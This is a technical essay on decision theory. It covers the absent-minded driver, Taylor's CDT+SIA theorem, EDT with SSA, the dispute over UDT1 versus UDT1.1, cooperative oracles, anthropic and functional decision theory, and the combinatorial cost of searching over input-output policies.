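In Piccione and Rubinstein's repair, the driver assumes that, whatever he does now, he will follow his plan at the other exit. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This works only if he counts visits to get his probability of being at the first exit, 3/5. With the SSA probability of 2/3, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would prefer to continue.

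Piccione and Rubinstein did not think this settled the matter, since they found both ways of reasoning about the other exit appealing and neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was no paradox. On their analysis, the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict.

### A condition for agents that update

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) connects this kind of reasoning with updateless decision theory. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, an agent starts in a fixed initial state and moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. In each state before the terminal one, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities for the next state. The agent remembers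 nothing from earlier steps, so its policy can depend only on the current observation. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

"Cartesian" refers to the division between the agent and its environment. The framework has to represent a prediction of the agent as another state in which the agent acts. It can therefore represent Counterfactual Mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, but someone has to decide in advance which parts of the world count as copies.

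Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever it would not cause. In Taylor's setting, the agent considers taking an action just this once and assumes that it follows its policy at every other step, even when the same observation comes up again. Let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under the policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The score of action a on observation o is then

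Σ F(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states in which the agent observes o. A policy meets Taylor's condition if, on every observation, each action that it takes with positive probability has the highest score. This is CDT combined with SIA, since F weights the states by expected visits. Dividing the weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but it would not change which action scores highest. Leaving them undivided also avoids dividing by zero for an observation that never occurs.

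For the driver, the weights are 1 and p:

| Action | Value at first exit (weight 1) | Value at second exit (weight p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4 − 3p | 1 | 4 − 2p |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 4p |

Continuing and exiting score equally at p = 2/3. For any smaller p, continuing scores higher, so the policy fails the condition because it sometimes exits. For any larger p, exiting scores higher, so the policy fails because it sometimes continues. In this problem, only the best policy, p = 2/3, meets the condition.

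The condition tests a policy the agent already has. It would not by itself lead the driver to 2/3, because at 2/3 both actions score 8/3, so he would be equally content to continue for certain.

Under this condition, an agent that updates on what it sees pays in Counterfactual Mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega runs a copy of the agent and shows it tails. An agent that sees tails then can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the copy after heads, and it expects half a visit to each position. Paying therefore scores $4,950 more than refusing, the same gain that Nesov calculated from before the toss.

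### Why the best policy passes

Taylor proves that every globally optimal policy, meaning every policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, meets the condition. The proof starts with a policy that sometimes takes action b on observation o, and shifts a small probability e from b to some other action a every time the agent observes o.

If only one visit to state s changed, the expected gain would be e × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]. The expected number of visits to s is F(s), so adding up the gains over all the states where the agent observes o gives e times the difference between the scores of a and b. This sum leaves out the effects of changing several visits in the same run, but those are of order e² or smaller, so they cannot reverse its sign when e is small enough.

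So if a scores higher than b, the agent can gain by shifting some probability from b to a. A globally optimal policy therefore never uses an action when another scores higher.

Under the driver's coin-toss policy, p = 0.5, continuing scores 3 and exiting scores 2, so raising p by 0.01 should gain about 0.01. The policy's value rises from 1.25 to 1.2597, a gain of 0.0097. The shortfall of 0.0003 comes from changing both choices at once. For any p, the difference between the scores is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the policy's value, 4p − 3p².

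A commenter pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this result using the same small shift of probability. Taylor's post adds the connection to UDT. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the older approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

Taylor did not know how to extend the theorem to cases where copies of the agent do not account for all of the dependence on its choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) takes up a similar question. One of its examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent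 will take only that box, and its predictions are 75 percent accurate. Under the prior, the expected value is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

The agent can model this predictor as one that runs a copy of it half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. It then expects one visit as the real agent and half a visit as the copy. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 on a visit as the copy and loses $1,000 on a visit as the real agent, so it scores $500,000 − $1,000 = $499,000 higher than taking both. Calculating with the prior gives the same difference.

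Where no such model with copies exists, Cooper and colleagues more directly assign the agent beliefs about whether it is part of the predictor. Their method works if the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities. If it can jump, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT agree with the best policy.

### Poor policies that also pass

The converse of the theorem is false, because even with a single input, a policy can meet the condition and be far from the best. Dai gave an example in the comments on Abram Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). The driver gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for driving past both, so he should always continue.

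Now suppose his policy is always to exit, so he is certain to be at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would take the next exit and get 0 instead of 1. He therefore has no reason to change, and the policy meets the condition. Dai thought this was "obviously crazy".

A policy that continues with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p² here. Continuing scores 4p and exiting scores 1. Always continuing and always exiting both meet the condition, and so does p = 1/4, where the scores are equal. That policy is worth 7/8, the lowest value of any policy in this game. It meets the condition because the slope of the value is zero there, as it would also be at a peak.

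UDT1 does not make this mistake, because it considers changing its response to the input everywhere that input occurs. Changing from "exit" to "continue" then raises the payoff from 1 to 2. Taylor calls every policy that meets her condition locally optimal, but here the term means something stronger. A map is locally optimal if changing its response to any one input, every time that input occurs, would not improve it. Always exiting meets Taylor's condition but is not locally optimal in this sense.

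With two inputs, a map can be locally optimal without being globally optimal. For example, a forgetful guard passes a red door and then a blue one, turning left or right at each. He sees the colour of the door in front of him but remembers nothing else. Turning left twice is worth 1, turning right twice is worth 2, and turning different ways is worth 0.

| Response at red | Response at blue | Payoff |
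|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2 |

If the guard's map sends him left at both doors, changing either response alone lowers his payoff from 1 to 0. Turning right at both doors is better, but requires changing both responses. A small change to both also lowers his payoff. If he turns right with probability e at each door, his expected payoff is 1 − 2e + 3e², which is below 1 for e between 0 and 2/3.

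There is also a randomized policy that no single change improves. If the guard turns right with probability 1/3 at each door, changing what he does at one door leaves his expected payoff at 2/3. This resembles the point in the copies game where both copies play 50/50. In the copies game, however, every definite map that no single change improves wins the full prize, while the guard can be stuck with one that gets him half of what he could get.

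Tie-breaking doesn't help him, because choosing right at both doors is the unique best map. UDT1.1 finds this map by comparing the four payoffs. UDT1 may miss it, just as it may ask for $10 rather than $20 in the earlier coin game, where the payoffs follow the same pattern.

Piccione and Rubinstein gave a similar example, in which a decision maker forgets their first move before making the second. One pair of moves is inferior, yet changing either move alone doesn't improve it. They contrasted this with problems where the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. In those problems, a plan is the best one if no single change improves it, judged at each decision point. For a forgetful agent, checking single changes is enough only under narrower conditions.

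Taylor hoped that a local condition might lead to fast algorithms in some cases. Tewolde and colleagues made the connection precise by proving that the policies consistent with CDT and SIA are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the prior expected utility. At these points, no small permitted change in the probabilities raises expected utility in proportion to the size of the change. Standard methods that climb the slope of a function can search for these points. Finding the best policy, however, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

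Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tried several such methods on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the global optimum, converged only on tiny problems. The methods that look only for a policy meeting the CDT condition scaled much further. Among these, regret matching methods, which shift probability towards actions that would have done better, were often orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods and found policies at least as good. But these methods don't guarantee that an agent will avoid stopping at the guard's left-left policy.

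### Evidential decision theory and the self-sampling assumption

Caspar Oesterheld proved a companion result in the comments on Taylor's post. It uses evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an action by how well the agent should expect to do given that it takes the action. When an agent takes an action on observation o, it has evidence that it takes the same action whenever it observes o. Oesterheld's version still assumes that the agent's responses to other observations stay the same.

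He combined this with SSA. The agent considers only the histories in which o occurs at least once, rescales their probabilities, and divides each history's probability equally among the moments when it observes o. The expected utility of a response is a sum over all these moments. If o occurs three times in a history, the agent divides that history's probability by three and then counts the result three times, so the division cancels out.

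The rescaling does not change the choice either, since the agent's response to o cannot affect whether it observes o at least once. The response also does not affect histories without o. The agent therefore chooses the response to o that maximizes its prior expected utility, given the rest of its policy. A globally optimal policy always meets this condition, because otherwise changing its response to o would improve it.

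For the original driver, the two halves of each two-exit trip add up again to give 4p − 3p², so an agent using EDT with SSA chooses p = 2/3 directly. In Dai's variant, the agent maximizes 1 − p + 2p² and always continues. But in the guard's problem it can stay at left-left, because at each door it holds its response to the other door fixed.

Oesterheld noted that when there is more than one observation, several policies might pass, and some might not be optimal. Tewolde and colleagues later described a hierarchy in which every globally optimal policy satisfies the EDT condition, and every policy that does also satisfies the CDT condition. Neither implication holds in reverse. The EDT and CDT conditions coincide when no input can arrive twice in one run, as with the guard.

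Dai doubted that the anthropic part was useful. He argued that ruling out histories without the current observation was useless at best and at worst prevented coordination between agents with different observations. Dropping that step and giving the agent realistic beliefs about its other responses would produce something close to UDT1. Oesterheld agreed that his version coordinates poorly across observations. He included the division among moments because people expect EDT to come with beliefs about one's location, but he added, "From a purely mathematical point of view, I think it's nonsense."

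Realistic beliefs about the other responses can also cause problems. Oesterheld mentioned an example by Vincent Conitzer in which an agent faces symmetric decisions on different observations. If the agent treats its choice on one observation as evidence about its choice on the other, the theorem for EDT and SSA no longer holds.

### Demski's equation

Demski had argued for some time that CDT and EDT give the same advice once a problem is carefully represented. He regarded updateless reasoning as a separate matter. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he wrote that Taylor's framework was better because it unified all three theories.

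One of his reasons was a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega simulates the agent in front of a small box with $100 and a large one with $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent faces the same two full boxes; otherwise, the large box is empty. An agent that sees both boxes full and is certain that it is real would take both for the extra $100. But then Omega would never have shown it a full large box, so it is reasoning from a situation that its own choice rules out.

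In Taylor's framework, an agent that sees two full boxes may be in the simulation. If its policy is to take only the large box, it expects one visit in the simulation and one in reality. Taking one box scores $1,000 + $1,000 = $2,000. Taking both scores $100 + $1,100 = $1,200, because doing so in the simulation leaves the real agent with only $100, so the policy meets the condition. A policy of taking both boxes fails the condition because an agent with that policy sees full boxes only in the simulation, where taking one box would give the real agent a better choice.

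Demski summed up the relationship by equating UDT1 with CDT plus SIA, and UDT1.1 with the same theory plus coordination. Dai's driver, who always exits for a payoff of 1, is a counterexample to the first equation. UDT1 requires him to continue, but CDT plus SIA allows him to keep exiting. Dai instead proposed ranking UDT1 above EDT plus SSA, and EDT plus SSA above CDT plus SIA. Demski accepted the correction and added it to the post. He later wrote that he no longer endorsed the research direction he had advocated there, though he stood by most of the specific observations.

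Dai ranks the theories by how well they coordinate choices across visits. CDT with SIA may fail to coordinate two visits with the same observation. EDT with SSA coordinates those but not visits with different observations. Dai thought that UDT1 could probably coordinate some visits with different observations, but that others seemed to require UDT1.1. UDT1 has this advantage over EDT with SSA only on the correlated reading. On the fixed-response reading, the two theories accept the same maps in Taylor's environments, and a guard who expects to turn left at the blue door turns left at the red one under either theory.

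## Two button games and the dispute over what the revision fixes

In the guard's problem, turning left twice and turning right twice are both equilibria, because changing only one turn improves neither. UDT1.1 finds the better of the two, so Dai's revision looks like a method for choosing among equilibria. Slepnev thought this was a misunderstanding. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he described two games played with buttons. He said that UDT1 can solve one of them even though it has several equilibria, and that the other requires UDT1.1 even though it has only one.

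### Pressing a button freely

Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. If both press 1, each wins $100. If both press 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. Both pressing 1 and both pressing 2 are equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing.

Slepnev is right that UDT1 solves this free-choice game if Alice and Bob run the same code and receive the same input. The agent then chooses one response for both rooms, so it compares $200 with $100. All three readings of UDT1 give $200, because the agent can prove what each response is worth, it has no responses to other inputs to hold fixed, and any sensible mathematical intuition will assign probability 1 to the same code giving the same output on the same input.

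But players called Alice and Bob may well know their own names. There are then two inputs, and the game is the earlier coin game with every prize multiplied by ten. As before, UDT1 can end up with the smaller prize, here $100, on the fixed-response reading and can prove nothing useful on the proof-based reading.

On the correlated reading, Alice's choice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to match her on each button. Let m₁ be the probability that Bob presses 1 if Alice does, and m₂ the probability that he presses 2 if she does. The expected value of pressing 1 is 100m₁ dollars and that of pressing 2 is 200m₂, so she presses 1 only if m₁ is more than twice m₂. If she thinks a match is equally likely with either button, she presses 2, even if she thinks matches are rare. She wrongly presses 1 if she strongly expects Bob to press 1 whatever she does. For example, if m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 0.4,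 she expects $90 from pressing 1 and $80 from pressing 2.

### Following instructions

In Slepnev's other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press. The two instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing.

Slepnev didn't say how the experimenter picks the instructions. We assume a separate fair coin toss decides each player's instruction, so that we can put a value on each map. Alice and Bob run the same code, and their only input is "press 1" or "press 2".

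| Map | Response to "press 1" | Response to "press 2" | Average win for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 2 | $500 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | $175 |
| Always 2 | 2 | 2 | $175 |
| Disobey | 2 | 1 | $0 |

Players who always press 1 obey only when told to press 1. Both obey a quarter of the time, exactly one obeys half the time, and neither obeys in the remaining quarter, so the average payoff is 0.25 × $500 + 0.5 × $100 = $175. UDT1.1 compares the four input-output maps and chooses the one that obeys, with no tie to break.

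UDT1 also obeys on the fixed-response reading. Obeying earns $500 instead of $100 if the other player obeys, and $100 instead of nothing if the other player disobeys. Mutual obedience is therefore the only equilibrium, and the agent finds it even if its assumptions about its other response are wrong. An agent that starts with the disobey map can raise its average from $0 to $175 by changing its response to either instruction, and then to $500 by changing its response to the other.

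Slepnev had the proof-based reading of UDT1 in mind. On the input "press 1", the agent looks for a proof of something like "if everyone who gets this instruction complies, utility is 500". It won't find one, because utility also depends on what a player does on the input "press 2". UDT1 therefore has no proof to act on, even though the right choice is obvious.

This failure comes partly from looking for exact values. An agent that obeys "press 1" must have either the obey map or the always-1 map, so it averages at least $175. An agent that disobeys must have either the disobey map or the always-2 map, so it averages at most $175. A commenter on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) described a version of UDT that looks for proofs that utility is *at least* some amount and takes the action with the highest provable minimum. The comment was about other games, but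 such an agent would also obey here without searching over maps, because obeying guarantees $175 and disobeying guarantees nothing. The same method doesn't help Dai's numbered copies, or Alice and Bob in the free-choice game when they know their names, because every single response in those games has a guaranteed minimum of zero.

The commenter arguing with Slepnev about the two games used the correlated reading and did not see why the instruction game needed UDT1.1. To the commenter, obeying seemed better unless the agent thought its own obedience made its copy less likely to obey. With fair coins, even this belief gives the agent no reason to disobey, because the worst average for obeying equals the best average for disobeying. The agent is indifferent only if it is certain that it presses the same button whatever its instruction.

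The exception matters when one instruction is more common than the other. Suppose each player's instruction is "press 1" with 80 percent probability. Always pressing 1 is then worth $352, and always pressing 2 is worth $52. An agent that is certain it presses the same button whatever its instruction compares these two values on the input "press 2", so it disobeys and presses 1. It also presses 1 on the input "press 1", so its belief about itself is correct, but each player wins $352 on average instead of $500.

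An agent that held the same belief but updated on the instruction "press 2" would compare $180 for obeying with $80 for disobeying, and would obey. The UDT1 agent does worse because it credits pressing 1 now with all the money it would win by pressing 1 on the other instruction, even though it would also win that money by obeying both instructions.

### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

Slepnev took his games to show that UDT1.1 is about "making more equilibria reachable" and does not select among them. The commenter replied that, by Taylor's theorem, a globally optimal map is an equilibrium, so an agent that picks the best map also picks an equilibrium. The commenter granted that UDT1 could plausibly solve the free-choice game, but only if it assumed a suitable correlation between Alice and Bob. Nothing in UDT1 would systematically make an agent believe in such correlations, so a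 guarantee would still require UDT1.1.

Slepnev then realized that they had been discussing different versions of both theories. He wanted proofs, while the commenter was thinking about what a good mathematical intuition would estimate. This difference explains nearly all of their disagreement about the instruction game. UDT1 fails the game on Slepnev's reading but solves it easily on the commenter's, except under the unusual beliefs just described.

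Slepnev and Taylor also disagree about what it means to change one response in the free-choice game. Slepnev treats a response as belonging to every instance of the agent that receives the input, while in Taylor's framework the agent considers acting differently on only one occasion. "Always 1" therefore satisfies her condition even when Alice and Bob have identical inputs, just as "always exit" does in Dai's version of the driver's problem. Someone who uses her condition as a stand-in for UDT1 will find an equilibrium selection problem that Slepnev does not.

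Slepnev's instruction game shows that searching over maps can be useful when there is only one equilibrium, but this doesn't imply that UDT1.1 never selects. If Alice and Bob know their names in the free-choice game, proof-based UDT1 can't establish what any response is worth. UDT1.1 can, because it considers both responses together. It then chooses the map worth $200 over the one worth $100, which seems to be selection.

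They also disagreed about ties. The commenter suggested that UDT1.1 essentially just added a tie-breaking rule. Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs one, including ordinary expected utility theory, and proposed a variant of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the two winning arrangements. For example, each copy might get $12 if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 for the reverse. UDT1.1 then has a unique best map. Proof-based UDT1 is still stuck because copy 1's choice doesn't determine the payoff by itself, and on the fixed-response reading the copies can end up with $10 each.

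The variant does help one of Dai's two losing agents. If the copies expect to differ, copy 1 now compares $12 for A with $10 for B and chooses A. Copy 2 compares $10 for A with $12 for B and chooses B, so they win the $12. Copies that expect to match still see nothing to gain from either option.

The post they were arguing under is itself about selecting equilibria. Slepnev had noticed that in a game where all players have the same utility function, everyone following UDT is a Nash equilibrium and gives everyone the highest expected utility they can get. He turned this into a rule that doesn't refer to the agent's own code: players should follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximizes everyone's expected utility, and stick to it however their beliefs change during the game. He thought people could use this rule in real life, whereas the usual form of UDT would require them to prove detailed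 theorems about other people's minds.

Slepnev also thought at first that an agent could follow the rule without assuming that others did. A reader objected that this isn't always best. In the free-choice game, Alice wins nothing by pressing 2 if Bob has decided to press 1. Slepnev agreed that it was better to say that an agent is justified in assuming the others use UDT, but he remained unsure about the idea. Under his rule, players take the best equilibrium, and the simplest one if several are equally good. This is close to what the commenter thought UDT1.1 did.

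### Cooperative oracles

The commenter hoped to extend UDT1.1's success to agents with different goals, and pointed to a construction that Garrabrant (2017) had outlined in *Cooperative Oracles*, from joint work with three colleagues. The construction builds on reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the same oracle. A program could do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. If the players in a game use a reflective oracle to predict each other, and each then takes its best action, they play a Nash equilibrium.

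Often the oracle could give more than one consistent set of answers. In the free-choice game, it could predict to Alice and Bob that the other will press 1, and both would then press 1, making the predictions correct. Predicting 2 to both would work equally well. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose answers are, roughly, Pareto optimal among the consistent ones, meaning that no other consistent set would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the free-choice game, it predicts that both press 2. The instruction game has only one equilibrium, so there are no alternatives to choose between. With Dai's numbered copies, two sets of answers are equally good, but either will do because both copies consult the same oracle.

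In Garrabrant's example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability from zero to one is consistent, and the cooperative oracle selects probability one, so both players cooperate.

Because the construction covers all possible programs, every program with some utility function has a counterpart with the opposite one. Any change that helps one program therefore hurts another, so every set of answers is Pareto optimal. To avoid this, Garrabrant proposed considering only the utility functions of programs that take part in the computation. For example, if a third party prefers that the two players defect, but neither player's program refers to it, its preference is ignored.

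The oracle can choose only between consistent answers and cannot control what the programs do with them. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma maximize their own payoffs, they defect, and an honest oracle has to predict this. Slepnev had been excited about reflective oracles until he saw that an oracle would need "a will of its own" to get such players to cooperate. He came to see the approach as one more solution imposed from the top down. He considers games with a shared utility function part of decision theory and bargaining between agents with different goals a separate subject.

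The commenter had in mind a more modest use of a cooperative oracle, in which agents would get their probabilities from it and maximize expected utility in the ordinary way. They would still reach only Nash equilibria, but roughly the best ones. This approach selects the same equilibrium as UDT1.1 when the agents' goals coincide, and it also applies when their goals differ.

This seems a reasonable way to generalize UDT1.1, though it avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that everyone has the same oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of this kind for any number of players and moves. Garrabrant stopped his series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper, and later said he did not intend to return to the subject.

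By 2019 Demski doubted that UDT would lead to a solution for separate agents. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he wrote that UDT1.1 ensures that an agent "can hunt stag with itself". In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. If both hunt hares, neither gains by switching to the stag alone, though both would prefer to share a stag. An agent and its copies can avoid settling for hares because they all choose an input-output map from the same prior.

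Separate agents have no such guarantee. Demski argued that they usually find an equilibrium by learning about each other through repeated play, real or imagined, and that an updateless agent can't do this because it chooses its policy before it looks at the evidence. Repetition also adds many new equilibria, some of them very bad, so it isn't a complete remedy. UDT1.1 therefore does not guarantee Alice and Bob $200 in the free-choice game if they are strangers with different priors. In the instruction game they don't need to know anything about each other, because obeying is best whatever the other does.

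### Linked decisions in anthropic decision theory

Slepnev also complained that two later theories, Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) and Yudkowsky's functional decision theory (FDT), "mystifyingly dropped that idea and went back to UDT1".

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, wanted to settle what agents should do in cases like Sleeping Beauty without deciding between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause. Before the experiment, she reasons that buying at £x will gain 2(1 − x) pounds on tails, because she wakes twice, and lose x pounds on heads. The average gain is 1 − 3x/2 pounds, so she should buy at any price below £2/3.

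Like the absent-minded driver, Beauty has only one input, so a search over maps would add nothing. This is also true of most of the paper, which is about identical agents.

For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong introduces linkings, which are restrictions on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Between identical agents, "we will decide differently" is not self-confirming, for the reason Dai gave with the numbered copies.

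Linkings can handle both button games. In the free-choice game, if Alice and Bob both believe that they will press the same button, each compares $200 with $100 and presses 2, which makes the belief true. In the instruction game, they can adopt the linking "either we both obey or neither of us does", compare $500 with nothing, and obey. This linking specifies how a response to one input relates to a response to another, which UDT1 leaves to an unspecified intuition. Slepnev's description of ADT as a return to UDT1 is therefore too harsh.

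He is right that Armstrong's definition includes no comparison of maps. When several linkings are available, the definition doesn't determine which one to adopt, so the copies still have to coordinate. In Dai's game, "copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B" is self-confirming, and so is the reverse. Even "both choose A" seems to qualify, since a copy that takes it as settled will choose A. Armstrong acknowledged a related gap in the theory, which is incomplete until agents with different interests have an agreed way to divide their gains. He set this aside because Sleeping Beauty doesn't require such an agreement.

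In one of his examples, the two agents may differ slightly in their preferences. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. If the price is below two thirds of a pound, or more than 5 pence above that, they can safely assume that they will act alike. Between those prices, neither buys if they decide without this assumption, so they do act alike. But if they made the assumption, an agent that valued the coupon at the extra 5 pence would have a reason to buy it when the other might not.

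Armstrong calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, both of which he regards as far more general. He doesn't say which version of UDT he means.

### The formula and the footnote in functional decision theory

An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, express this as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

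Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and V is utility. G is a graph that describes how changing one fact would affect others, including mathematical facts such as the output of a function. The "do" means that the agent supposes its function returns the action a on input x and traces the effects through the graph. The agent returns the action with the highest expected utility.

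The formula uses x the way UDT1 uses its input, only to pick which output the agent imagines changing. It also searches over single responses, so Slepnev's complaint is correct about the formula itself.

A footnote in the same paper, however, says that in the version the authors prefer, agents "iterate over policies (mappings from observations to actions) rather than actions". They add that this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas, though not in the paper. The natural way to write their preferred version is to replace the action with a complete map π:

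π* = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π)).

The agent then returns π*(x). This is UDT1.1's procedure with a particular account of what would follow from each map. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore kept Dai's idea, but the formula they published searches over single responses.

They could leave it in a footnote because it makes no difference in their examples. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy will rescue it only if it will pay her $1,000 in the city. The outcome depends on what the agent does on one input, arriving in the city, so the best response is the same one the best map assigns to that input.

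When several inputs matter, the published formula is incomplete in much the same way as UDT1. To use it in the instruction game, the agent needs a graph showing how changing its response to "press 1" affects its response to "press 2". The formula behaves like the fixed-response reading of UDT1 if the second response stays the same, and like the correlated reading if the two change together. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for constructing the graph and called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

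Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, raised the same difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He asked whether an agent can suppose that FDT gives a different output for one problem while holding fixed FDT's output for another. If it can't, he warned, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. A failure of this kind occurs in the instruction game with uneven odds, where the UDT1 agent disobeys "press 2" because of what pressing 1 would win on the other instruction.

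Choosing a complete map removes this difficulty, since every map specifies both responses. It doesn't answer Schwarz's broader objection. An agent that supposes its function is some other map still supposes something mathematically false, and Schwarz knew of no good theory of how to reason from such a supposition.

The footnote didn't satisfy one commenter in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, who called FDT a "downgrade" because it lacked the UDT1.1 fix. In the same discussion, Soares said that he and Yudkowsky don't call their theory UDT because Dai doesn't endorse FDT's emphasis on causal-style graphs for reasoning about impossible suppositions. That reason is unrelated to maps. Soares recalled that Dai was hoping for an approach based on conditioning under uncertainty about logic, and that this was one reason Dai declined to be a coauthor.

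Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that FDT agents consider which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. An output could be an action or a complete policy, so this description fits both versions.

A more recent objection to the published formula concerns games in which an agent and its clone receive different roles after the copying. Suppose one of them can give up $1 so that the other gets $10, and each cares only about its own money. Before a fair draw for the roles, a policy of giving is worth $4.50 on average. An agent that already knows it is the giver only loses $1 by giving. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that FDT updates on its role in such games and UDT does not, so an FDT agent that expected such a game would switch to UDT. After a reader's comment, the author added that this applies to the published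 formulation of FDT and not necessarily to the one that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

UDT1 would already give in the $1 gift example, just as it pays in Counterfactual Mugging, so an agent can avoid this loss without comparing complete input-output maps.

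## What it costs to search every map over a tree of observations

Comparing complete input-output maps has been easy so far because every game needed only four. An agent that acts for longer needs a response to many more inputs. An input includes everything the agent remembers, so seeing rain and then sun is a different input from seeing sun and then rain, and the map needs an entry for each.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a sequence of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, uses a simple model to show how quickly the number of maps grows.

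### The model

An agent acts for n steps. It has a finite set of actions, A, and receives observations from a finite set, O. A history is the string of observations so far. The agent acts first on the empty history, before it has seen anything, and then again after every observation except the last. The model has three more parts:

- A policy π, which assigns an action to every history shorter than n. This is an input-output map with histories as its inputs.
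- A utility between 0 and 1 for every complete history of n observations.
- An environment e, which gives the probabilities of the next observation. These may depend on the history so far and on the whole of π.

The model can represent Omega because the environment depends on the whole policy. In the two steps of Counterfactual Mugging, the agent observes the coin and then what happened to its money. After heads, the probability of seeing "won $10,000" depends on what π assigns to tails, a history that did not occur.

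The environment can also depend on what the agent would do later. In XOR Blackmail, one of Diffractor's examples, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that would pay gets the letter 99 percent of the time and loses $199 on average, $100 to termites and $99 to Omega. An agent that would refuse gets the letter 1 percent of the time and loses only the $100 to termites.

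### Counting the maps

Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions. With n = 3, there is one empty history, two histories of one observation and four histories of two, so the agent has seven decision points. A map assigns one of the two actions to each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 maps. In general, there are 2ⁿ − 1 decision points and 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 1) maps.

| Steps | Decision points | Maps |
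|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Adding a step squares the number of maps and then doubles it, because the agent needs a first action, a map of the old size to follow if it sees one observation, and another to follow if it sees the other. A computer that evaluated a billion maps per second would take about two seconds to evaluate every map for five steps and about 292 years for six.

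For other sets O and A, the number of maps is |A| raised to the power 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹. Extra observations increase this number more than extra actions do, because they increase the exponent. With ten observations and two actions, there are about 2.6 × 10³³ maps for three steps. Diffractor rounds the exponent to |O|ⁿ and calls the running time double-exponential, since n appears in the exponent of an exponent. The running time also includes the time needed to evaluate each map, but this hardly matters by comparison. These counts assume that the agent chooses definite actions. If it may also choose probabilities, there are infinitely many maps even for one step.

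As McAllister noted, an agent that remembers the best map has to search only once. Storing the map for ten steps takes only 1,023 bits. But this only saves the agent from repeating the search at the other nine steps, which is little help if it can't finish the first search.

### Two cheaper searches

A UDT1 agent with two actions compares two expected utilities at each step, or 20 over ten steps. It considers histories it never reaches only when they affect these comparisons.

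This exception leaves out some of the computation. On the correlated reading, a response's score is a weighted average over all the maps that contain it. Each of the two responses to the present history appears in half of the maps, so computing both averages exactly could take as many evaluations as the whole UDT1.1 search. UDT1 takes less computation only if its mathematical intuition has a shortcut, which Dai did not specify.

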